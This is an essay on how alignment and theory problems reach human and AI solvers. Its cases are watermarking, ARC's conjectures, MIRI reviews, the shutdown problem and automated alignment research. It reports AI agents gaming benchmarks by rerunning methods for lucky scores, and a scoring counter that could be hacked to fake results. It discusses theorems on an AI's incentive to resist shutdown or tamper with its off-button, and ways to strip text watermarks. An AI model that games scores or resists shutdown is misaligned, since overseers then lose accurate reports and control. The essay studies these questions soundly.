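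Whoever poses a problem can also say beforehand what a negative answer would change, as ARC did for its no-coincidence conjecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the stability condition is necessary. If someone proved that every protocol that avoids obfuscation needs this condition, developers would know not to rely on debate alone for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. AISI suspects that constructing a good estimator requires exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. A proof would weaken the case for expecting training to find a good estimator, so researchers would have to look for further assumptions that make the task easier.

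Other questions on the same list are equally exact but matter less. AISI asks whether theorists can remove any of the factors in the bound on the estimator's size. Removing d², where d is the number of rounds, would make the bound 36 times smaller in a six-round debate. Removing 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, would make the bound about a billion times smaller when q is ten, and could make it practical to debate arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence.

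## Why theorists took up some statements and left others

A problem can be exact and relevant to safety and still attract almost no theorists. Watermarking is the best example of a problem that attracted many theorists even though many alignment researchers consider it irrelevant. It had a very different reception from ARC's prize questions about matrices, MIRI's problems in logic and the puzzle of how to build an AI that lets people switch it off.

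### Watermarks for AI-written text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability p for each possible next token, and a program then picks one at random according to these probabilities. Soon after joining OpenAI in 2022, Aaronson proposed making this choice with numbers that only look random. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the token with the largest r^(1/p). To anyone without the key, each token still seems to be chosen with probability p, so, as Aaronson emphasizes, the text loses no quality.

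Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document and give each token a score of −ln(1 − r). The tokens that the program picked tend to have a high r, and therefore a high score. In text written without the key, the score averages 1. When the program chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token's score averages 1.5. A hundred such choices would total about 150, while ordinary text of that length would total about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. When the model is certain of the next token, the score averages 1 again, so a text that allows only one sensible wording can't carry a watermark.

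OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it worried that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has used a very similar scheme in Gemini, though by late 2025 it had given few people access to the detector.

Cryptographers saw that users might notice the watermark, because the same few preceding tokens always produce the same values of r. Someone who repeats a question many times may see the model keep making the same choices. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined undetectability with a test. An adversary without the key submits as many prompts as its time allows, basing each on the answers so far, and then has to say whether it has been talking to the original model or the watermarked one. The watermark is undetectable if no polynomial-time adversary does noticeably better than guessing.

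This is close to the signature game, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir could solve it with standard tools. Their program lets the model write normally until the text contains so much randomness that the same opening will almost certainly never occur again. It then uses that opening and the key to generate the numbers for the rest of the text, so the numbers look fresh every time. Anyone who could distinguish them from truly random numbers could also break a pseudorandom function, which cryptographers already assume is infeasible.

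The same paper proves that a user who can have the model continue any text can produce a text with almost no trace of the key by asking for one token at a time. Each one-token answer has to follow the model's ordinary probabilities even for a fixed key, because otherwise someone could repeat the question and notice the difference.

More positive and negative results followed. In 2024 Christ and Gunn designed strings that look random to outsiders but that the key holder can recognise even after random errors in a constant fraction of the symbols. These gave undetectable watermarks that survive random substitutions and deletions. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues had shown that an attacker without the key can remove any watermark, given a way to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and a way to make small random changes that often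 preserve its quality. After enough changes, the attacker has a good answer almost unrelated to the original. The proof assumes that small changes can lead from one good answer to most of the others.

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have complained that watermarking is about stopping undergraduates from cheating on term papers, when they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity. He replies that it raises a general question: in what sense can one stamp an AI so that people can always recognise its outputs? The existing schemes are far from answering it. A student can defeat Aaronson's by asking for an essay in French and translating it, and a capable AI that wanted to hide its authorship could surely do the same. He would like a watermark in the ideas and not just the words, but doesn't know how to define one.

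The complaint is mostly fair, but cryptographers worked on the problem anyway. The game was of a familiar type, they had tools that fitted it, and a better definition, a new construction or an attack could each be enough for a paper.

### Two questions about incomplete matrices

In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* posed two questions that require no knowledge of AI. Both concern positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices, which are symmetric tables M, such as tables of correlations, for which vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, and C and D. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, here about 26 degrees, so A and D can be at most 78 degrees apart and their correlation must be at least 0.21. If it is given as 0, no values for the two missing correlations will make the table PSD, even though the known correlations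 among any three of the four quantities are consistent.

The first question is whether an algorithm, given m entries of an n × n table including the diagonal, can decide in time of order nm if the rest can be filled in to make the table PSD. In the second question, the algorithm receives a full table A and a list of m positions, and must find a PSD table that agrees with AAᵀ in those positions, again in time of order nm. AAᵀ itself is one such table, but computing all of it by the standard method takes about n³ steps. With n = 10,000 and m = 50,000, n³ is 2,000 times nm.

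ARC offered $5,000 for each question and said exactly what it would accept. It would take either an algorithm or a lower bound based on any hardness assumption in the literature. For the first question, it was enough to prove the task at least as hard as multiplying full matrices. ARC allowed small errors ε but wanted the running time to depend only logarithmically on ε. Winners could publish independently, or become co-authors if their result became a significant part of a paper.

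Nobody submitted a full solution. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three awards of $500. One went to Elad Hazan, who had solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a paper. Another went to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis they posted in a comment, and the third to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to computing the γ₂ norm. Hazan and Ben-David are professors of computer science, so the questions reached people with relevant expertise. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It guessed that a running time polynomial in 1/ε was possible, but expected even that to be challenging.

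A few months later, Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst achieved this in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024). He rewrites both questions as semidefinite programs, a standard type of optimization problem. For the first question, he defines a function f of m variables that is 0 at the origin. If f is negative anywhere, the table has no PSD completion. His method searches for a point where f is negative, and each step mainly requires finding the top eigenvector of a table with only m known entries. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total time is the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^(3/2).

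How useful this method is depends on the precision, ε. In the example with n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 gives about 5 × 10⁷ steps, fewer than the 5 × 10⁸ that ARC had asked for. An ε of one in a million gives about 5 × 10¹³ steps, or 50 times as many as n³. If the number of steps depended logarithmically on ε, the difference between the two cases would be almost negligible.

By then ARC had dropped the requirement that motivated the questions. It had been looking for a method G that estimates the value of an expression from an argument π, such as a list of m entries of AAᵀ. The true value of vᵀAAᵀv is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. ARC had hoped that G's estimate would also be a quadratic function of v that is never negative, but after the contest it expected such an estimate to be too hard to compute.

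Eric Neyman of ARC had found a related obstacle. Suppose π proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Ideally, G would then never give a negative estimate for f(x). Neyman proved that no fast estimator can guarantee this and meet ARC's other requirements unless P = PP. PP is a class of problems that includes, for example, deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. It contains NP, so hardly anyone expects it to equal P. ARC now requires G's estimate to be non-negative only if G also receives a proof for that particular x. For the matrices, G may therefore use a table that is not PSD until someone points out a v for which the result is negative, and then it must correct the table.

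The contest was therefore useful to ARC even though nobody won it. It cost $1,500 in prizes and helped ARC drop a requirement that might have wasted much more of its time. It was less useful to anyone who hoped to contribute to alignment by answering the questions, because ARC had changed its plans by the time Angell published. When ARC announced its White-Box contest in 2026, it said in a footnote that its earlier prize problems had been "either more pedagogical or less central" to its agenda, but it didn't say which description applied to the matrix questions.

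### A question that travelled by conversation

Some problems reach theorists without a prize or even a written announcement. Neyman told Aaronson about one that concerns how much a record of training helps people understand a network. In the abstract version, f is an easily computed function that turns a string x of n² bits into a string of n bits. One can think of x as the training data and f(x) as the trained model. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. The problem is whether there is always an easily computed summary of x, with length proportional to n, from which those facts are still easy to compute.

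Aaronson soon had a possible counterexample. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let f(x) be bˣ modulo N, where b is a fixed number. The facts to compute are the values of cˣ modulo N for other numbers c. A short summary does exist, since it is enough to know the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With N = 33, for example, that product is 20, so 2⁴⁷ leaves the same remainder as 2⁷, which is 29. But calculating this summary for a large N seems to require the factors of N, and Aaronson sees no other short summary that would do. (He calls b a generator of all the remainders that have no factor in common with N. No single number generates them all, but the argument works if the powers of b take as long as possible to repeat.)

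The example doesn't settle the question, since it assumes that factoring is hard and that no other summary exists. But Aaronson, a good theorist, engaged with the question almost at once, because Neyman had stated it in terms of complexity theory and there was a well-known function to try it on.

### MIRI's problems and their reviewers

MIRI's agent-foundations agenda asked how a system should reason when it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. For example, what probability should it give to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7? The digit is already determined, so standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, but anyone who can't compute it would say 1/10. The agenda also asked about systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system might try to prove that its next version is safe before installing it, and that version would have to do the same for its successor. Gödel's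 theorems limit what a logical system can prove about itself, so it isn't obvious how any version could trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge and organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science, assessed most of these results. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

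Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains one admiring report from an outside academic. The report is about a program that lets a proof assistant reason about its own proofs, through as many layers as its assumptions about very large sets allow. The reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

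The other outside reviewers were much less impressed. One paper defined a property called uniform coherence. A program with this property assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as a number n grows. A reviewer asked why anyone should want this particular property. The paper's program takes a number of steps doubly exponential in n. If that means 2^(2ⁿ), n = 10 would require about 10³⁰⁸ steps. The reviewer also suspected that no algorithm could determine how far the program's current answer was from its final one. The reviewer called the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area.

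Another paper considered forecasts of computations whose results arrive with ever longer delays. If the nth result takes eⁿ steps to arrive, a forecaster has seen only about log T results after T steps and can't tell which forecasting strategy is best. The paper therefore aimed for a weaker goal under strong assumptions. One reviewer found gaps in the proof but thought they could be repaired with considerable effort. The same reviewer thought it might be self-defeating to allow unlimited computing power in a problem that arises only because computing power is limited. Another reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

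Open Philanthropy judged the work it reviewed from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers doubted that MIRI's research agenda would help much, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year it would have recommended for maximal growth. It still wanted to support one of the few groups working on the subject, and after reconsidering, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

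Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the technical criticisms but not the standard behind them, because MIRI wasn't trying to produce practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal prediction can't be computed at all, so he regarded even a doubly exponential method as progress. He found neither of the two papers on probabilities especially compelling on its own. He cared that their simple methods were hard to combine, and that trying to combine them had led MIRI to logical induction, a more general theory.

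Soares also explained that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to find easy results there that others had missed. This may be a good strategy for a small institute, but it makes recruiting outsiders harder. A professor whose tools don't apply has to learn a new subject before finding out whether it is worthwhile. Soares admitted that he found it very hard to convey the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of questions.

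Some people outside MIRI did work on its problems. Ramana Kumar, who wrote the admired paper with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein, was a major contributor to the proof assistant they used. Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, worked with two MIRI researchers on a question about players who learn to predict one another, which game theorists had already been asking. Both collaborated with MIRI rather than answering a published question independently, and both worked on problems that overlapped with an existing field.

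MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to spend $5 million on prizes for open technical questions. Money probably would not have removed the main obstacle, since most outside reviewers doubted that these were the right questions.

### An off-switch for decision theorists

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent without this incentive, and none of their proposals worked. In 2022 a contest invited the public to try the same problem.

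*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* mentioned prizes of up to $100,000, though the organisers expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants had 500 words to propose a solution, define the problem more rigorously or "suggest other ways to make progress". Readers immediately criticised the subjective criteria and the choice of judges. One reader counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four judges. The organisers replied that they would have preferred precise criteria, but that many core alignment problems were not yet clear enough to allow them.

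Another researcher commented that the technical side of the problem was already mostly solved, and listed several papers with mathematical proofs. The organisers considered the problem one of the most important difficulties in alignment. Competent people therefore disagreed about whether the problem was still open, as well as how to solve it.

The contest nevertheless produced exact results. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, it received 118 entries together with a parallel contest on another problem. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive requirements are incompatible. The first applies when two actions carry the same risk of shutdown, and says that the agent should prefer the one with the higher average value. The second says that the agent should prefer one action to another if it is better in the case of shutdown and also better in the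 case of no shutdown. This prevents the agent from paying to change the risk. These made-up numbers show how the requirements conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| D | 90% | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |

A is better than B in both cases, so the agent prefers A to B. B and C carry the same risk and B has the higher average, so it prefers B to C. C is better than D in both cases, so it prefers C to D. D and A carry the same risk and D has the higher average, so it prefers D to A. Whatever the agent chooses, it would therefore rather have chosen something else.

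The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, who then wrote about the problem for other philosophers. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls this an engineering problem but gives decision theorists a reason to work on it. He expects a solution to consist of conditions on the agent's preferences, a proof that these produce the right behaviour, and a way to train agents to meet them, and decision theorists have long experience with the first two.

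His first theorem looks almost obvious. Suppose the agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and that it could lower this to 10 per cent by interfering. It will interfere if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get someone to press the button if it prefers the opposite. A second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

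The theorems are useful mainly because they list their assumptions. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one, so researchers can ask, for each one, whether they could train a useful agent to violate it. In his contest entry, Thornley argued for dropping completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who can't decide between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers one dollar more. Thornley wants agents to be undecided in this way between any two futures in which people press the button at different times. He suggested placing an agent in the same situation repeatedly and rewarding it for choosing such futures equally often.

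Other theorists responded to the problem, often by changing it. In a comment on Akash's (2023) announcement of the winners, Ryan Carey argued that researchers should aim for a different property, "shutdown instructability", which begins with obeying an instruction to shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents each action as a pair, with the shutdown instruction as a separate part, and requires that preferences about one part not depend on the other. Its requirements for AI safety include incomplete preferences, as in Thornley's proposal, and non-Archimedean utilities, which allow some goods to matter infinitely more than others.

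In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems show as much as people think. He replaces the shutdown button with a general request and lets the agent cause its own shutdown, since that might be desirable if it were about to do great harm. He considers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent that cares about people, among other things, might not want to keep running in that case. The usual argument, that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent survives, therefore needs further assumptions about what the agent values.

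Thorstad focuses on Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground but drops it when asked. He takes this to show that preferences can depend on whether someone has made a request. Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering, but worried that the dislike might not extend to every form of tampering, or that an attractive enough opportunity might outweigh it. The dispute is therefore partly about how reliable training can be, and no theorem in either paper settles that.

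Thorstad also questions the evidence that shutdown resistance is widespread and argues that the proposed solutions reduce performance too much. He objects to the motivation for the problem, but he does so in a detailed paper about it. Thornley moved the question into philosophy, where he found readers who considered it normal to dispute a theorem's assumptions and who could publish the results.

### Comparing the explanations

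Researchers give several reasons why theorists leave alignment problems alone. The table compares eight of them with what happened.

| Possible obstacle | Watermarking | Matrix completion | MIRI's problems | Shutdown problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague success criterion | Only at first, though watermarks in ideas still lack a definition | No | Yes, reviewers asked why these properties mattered | Yes in the contest, less so in the theorems |
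| Moving target | New definitions added to old ones | Yes, ARC dropped its requirement | Partly, logical induction replaced two earlier approaches | Yes, respondents changed the requirements |
| Missing tools | No | Partly, known methods were too slow at high precision | Often, and by choice | No, decision theory supplied them |
| Excessive difficulty | No for the basic version | Probably | Mixed, reviewers thought some results too easy | Not clear |
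| Little academic credit | No | Probably not, ARC let winners publish | Yes, Soares called the work an awkward fit for academia | No, once it reached philosophy journals |
| Unconvincing motivation | Yes for alignment researchers | Solvers didn't need one | Yes | Disputed |
| Small reward | No prize | $5,000 per question | Prizes only planned | $16,000 for the best entry |
| No route to the right readers | No | No, professors replied | Partly | At first, until Thornley wrote for philosophers |

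The size of the reward explains very little about which statements theorists took up. Watermarking had no prize, yet theorists responded to it most actively. Prize money can attract entries, as it did for ARC's ELK contest and White-Box Estimation Challenge, but entries are not the same as sustained work by people with the relevant training.

Vagueness is also less of an obstacle when the people who take up a question know how to make it exact. Aaronson started with a method, and cryptographers then supplied the definition. The contest organisers couldn't say precisely what would count as solving the shutdown problem, but Thornley and Snyder found parts of it that they could state and prove. By contrast, the matrix questions were about as exact as a question can be, and so is ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which also has no published answer.

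An unconvincing motivation seems to deter theorists mainly when the mathematics doesn't interest them for other reasons. Cryptographers could enjoy watermarking even if it had nothing to do with superintelligence. MIRI's reviewers had no other reason to like uniform coherence, so they looked at its motivation more closely and found it weak.

The best explanation for these cases is that theorists took up problems when they had suitable tools and specialists valued partial results. In watermarking, each new attack or definition gave the next group something to work on. Researchers could make similar progress on the shutdown problem once Thornley had broken it into assumptions that others could reject one at a time. Theorists had tools for the matrix questions, but the solution required a large step beyond them, and a solver who fell short could expect about $500. The explanation also fits Aaronson's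 quick response to Neyman's question, since a single candidate counterexample was already interesting.

Four cases are too few to show which of eight explanations is right, particularly when the cases differ in so many ways at once. They also include only attempts that people wrote about. ARC said only that it had received "a number of" useful submissions on the matrix questions, and nobody knows how many other people worked on them and sent nothing. Mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. Aaronson is an exception, since he has written that he and Dunbar have not managed to answer the no-coincidence question. If he hadn't, a search of the literature would have shown only their paper on how to pose it.

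## Writing problem statements for AI solvers

ARC's researchers had spent around six months on a conjecture that strengthens the matching sampling principle, their belief that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. They were about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture. In their note of 4 December 2026, Hilton and colleagues conclude that they put far too much work into it, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such an exact problem.

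### A total that is infinite for sampling

The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling, in the sense that its "cumulative squared error" is finite. Hilton and colleagues describe this quantity only as one that is infinite for random sampling, but a natural definition fits. Give an estimator enough time for one run of the program, then for two runs, then three, and add up its expected squared errors. If the output of a single run has variance 1, sampling has an expected squared error of 1/N after N runs. Its total is therefore

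1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

This total is about 7.5 after a thousand runs and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. Halving every error would only halve the total, so no constant-factor improvement to sampling makes it finite. To do that, an estimator has to beat sampling by a factor that grows slightly faster than ln N. ARC calls this a logarithmic speedup, and it is a small advantage, since ln N is only about 14 when N is a million.

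ARC found mechanistic estimators that achieve this speedup for several problems, including estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. When each clause of the formula lists three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true, a random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. It satisfies two clauses that share no variables with probability 49/64, or 76.6 per cent. That probability rises to 78.1 per cent if both clauses contain x, and falls to 75 per cent if one contains x and the other "not x". A long formula has many such overlaps. The method that Hilton and colleagues published in May adds one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each addition, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining clauses.

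The second case is the value of a contraction of random tensors. Tensors are tables with any number of dimensions, and contracting them generalizes matrix multiplication. The third is the covariance of the outputs when random data pass through a series of linear maps. In this third case, the estimator achieves the speedup even for the worst possible maps.

### The counterexample

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, wrote the published description of the counterexample as a short summary of the internal model's output. It describes a program with B layers, each of which uses random lookup tables to send each of B states to another state. The input determines the starting state, which the tables map through every layer to a final state. The output depends on which half of the states contains that final state. Inputs are divided into groups, and different groups use different tables.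 The first layer has an enormous number of groups. Each later layer merges every B⁴ groups into one, until all inputs use the same table in the last layer.

Following a path directly takes B lookups. But random tables often send two states to the same place, and two paths that meet stay together as long as they use the same tables. The program therefore prepares a path from state 1 starting at every layer, follows the input's own path until it meets a prepared one, and jumps to the end of that prepared path. If B is 65,536, each prepared path covers 7,132 layers, so about nine jumps are enough. A special encoding of the tables also lets the program extend all the prepared paths by one layer at once, with little computation.

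The conjecture allows an estimator as much time as a given number of runs of the program, so sampling is harder to beat when the program runs quickly. The shortcut makes each run faster, but it apparently doesn't speed up estimating the average over all inputs by a comparable amount.

The counterexample, which ARC checked in Lean, disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only lookups in random tables. Extending the result to ordinary computing time may require assuming that some computation is hard, so Hilton and colleagues call their main conjecture only "very likely false".

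### What ARC wanted from the conjecture

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so nobody can simply tell an AI system to search for mechanistic estimators. Finite cumulative squared error is a purely formal property, so if every problem had a mechanistic estimator with this property, ARC might have found such estimators by having AI systems search for the property alone.

The counterexample rules out the strongest version of this plan. Even if the conjecture had been true, an AI system searching for low error could have found a better way to sample without explaining anything. Some quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random samples with evenly spread ones, also have finite cumulative squared error. For example, one can average a smooth curve by measuring its height at N evenly spaced points. The squared error typically falls at least as fast as 1/N², so its sum over all N is finite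 (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64). But this method assumes that the curve behaves between the points much as it does at them, which a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume.

Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give AI systems this property as a target, since many of their mechanistic estimators have it. The result only slightly lowered their confidence in the matching sampling principle, but it made them more doubtful that the principle has a simple formal substitute. They estimate that the work took about a person-year, and call it a "strategic mistake" even given what they knew at the time. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

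### A hypothesis in cryptography

Cryptographers had a similar experience earlier in the year. Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues proposed the low-norm Nullstellensatz hypothesis in a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). It concerns equations such as z − xy = 0, which makes z the logical AND of x and y when all three are 0 or 1. Whenever this equation holds, the polynomial zw − xyw must be zero, because it equals w·(z − xy). The hypothesis was that, for a particular system of AND equations, every polynomial that must be zero can be shown to be zero in this way with fairly small coefficients, whose absolute values add up to at most polynomially more than those of the original polynomial.

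Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, proves that the total sometimes has to be exponentially larger. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro discovered the core idea, and Jin verified the proof and reorganized it for clarity. The argument also gives the first lower bound of its type for a related kind of proof whose variables are 1 or −1, where earlier bounds covered only 0 or 1. Other theorists can therefore use the refutation for more than ruling out the hypothesis.

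Naor wanted cryptographers to publish puzzles so that anyone who could break an assumption had a way to prove it. Language models make it easy to look for such a break before anyone builds on a new assumption. But if a model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the assumption is true.

### Inviting language models to compete

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already planned for AI solvers when it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May. It encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, and did not require them to understand the code they submitted. ARC explained that progress on some of its core problems now looked possible by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", meaning repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that improve its score. Language models were quickly getting better at this, and ARC wanted to be ready to use them.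 It wasn't sure it could learn anything general from entries written mostly by models, but thought the experiment was worthwhile.

ARC also warned that the software that counted each program's operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. Because the score depended on both the error and the number of operations, a program that secretly ran 100 times as many samples as it reported would cut its error, and its score, by a factor of about 100. This would look like a breakthrough to anyone who hadn't read the code. ARC made contestants responsible for preventing such cheating, even if another person or an AI had written their code.

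### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a 2026 Anthropic test of automated researchers on alignment. The test covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small language model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on a single GPU.

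The success criterion was exact. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on each. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap.

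For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues see the result mainly as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find. Agents that started from a human idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is harder to explain by the unequal conditions.

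Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because progress depended on scarce human time, and partly because benchmarks can measure success. They contrast these problems with others, such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people can't easily check an answer. They also considered the problems they chose safer to automate, because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works rather than a fallible person.

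That is only partly true. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, and people chose all of them after reading about 25 examples and 25 responses for each. The check that a method had not damaged the model's other abilities was also loose, usually allowing a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell after training on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every method passed the check.

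The agents sometimes cheated as well. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, 26 of them because an agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The results of an earlier experiment, which Anthropic announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), did not transfer as well. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on code. Anthropic acknowledged that the original task suited automation because it had one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less clearly defined.

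### When human judgement is the only check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) examines the problems that Chen and colleagues left out. It argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, the research will contain it and nobody will correct it.

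The most important such task is the final one. In the plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines, that task is to estimate the overall probability that the next AI system is not scheming against its developers. Even if each piece of research is correct, people could combine the pieces into a conclusion that is far too confident. For example, they might treat related evidence as independent, like a judge who counts ten studies based on the same faulty data as ten separate pieces of evidence. It is easy to make this mistake with reviews by copies of one language model, since the copies are likely to share blind spots.

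Chen and colleagues cite this argument and accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind, so their study doesn't refute it. It shows what agents can do once someone has chosen good benchmarks. Choosing them is partly a fuzzy task, and if nobody has thought to measure a failure, agents have no benchmark score to improve.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Theorists face their own version of this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results together, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. To learn what one central component of the proof achieved, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which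 assembled the answer from statements scattered throughout the paper.

Aaronson thinks anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, so he doesn't think mathematicians should ask AI companies to leave theirs alone. But he expects people who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI too.

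STOC has changed its rules for 2027 for similar reasons. The programme committee's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone asked. An author can submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers make every submission public. Everyone may use language models, but STOC accepts only human authors and gives substantial weight to clear exposition. An author must also explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The public list for STOC 2027 contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

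A computer-checked proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but alignment researchers usually need to know more. Lean could confirm that ARC's counterexample was valid, but ARC's researchers had to understand it to tell that it was more than a loophole.

### What becomes scarce

These cases suggest that exact statements have become more valuable, because they are now more likely to get answers. In 2023, ARC offered prizes for its two matrix questions and received no full solution. Now anyone can give a draft conjecture to a model on the day they write it. If the conjecture is false, finding out early could save months of work. The cases are a biased sample, though, since people seldom announce that a model failed to solve their problem. Some exact statements, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, also remain unanswered.

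Others expect that choosing the statement will be the scarce work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that once machines can prove theorems on demand, deciding which questions deserve attention becomes a central part of a mathematician's job. He thinks AI can help people explore and evaluate questions but can't decide what matters to them. Mathematicians have traditionally not rewarded this work. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes an unwritten rule that definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. If that continues, the people best able to turn a safety concern into a good definition will have little professional reason to do it.

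The second view seems closer to the truth for alignment. Theorists wanted to know whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true, and the proof answered that question, however badly written it was. ARC wanted estimators that explain networks, but cumulative squared error was only a substitute for that goal. A capable solver makes such a substitute riskier because it is more likely to find an answer that satisfies the problem as written but not its purpose.

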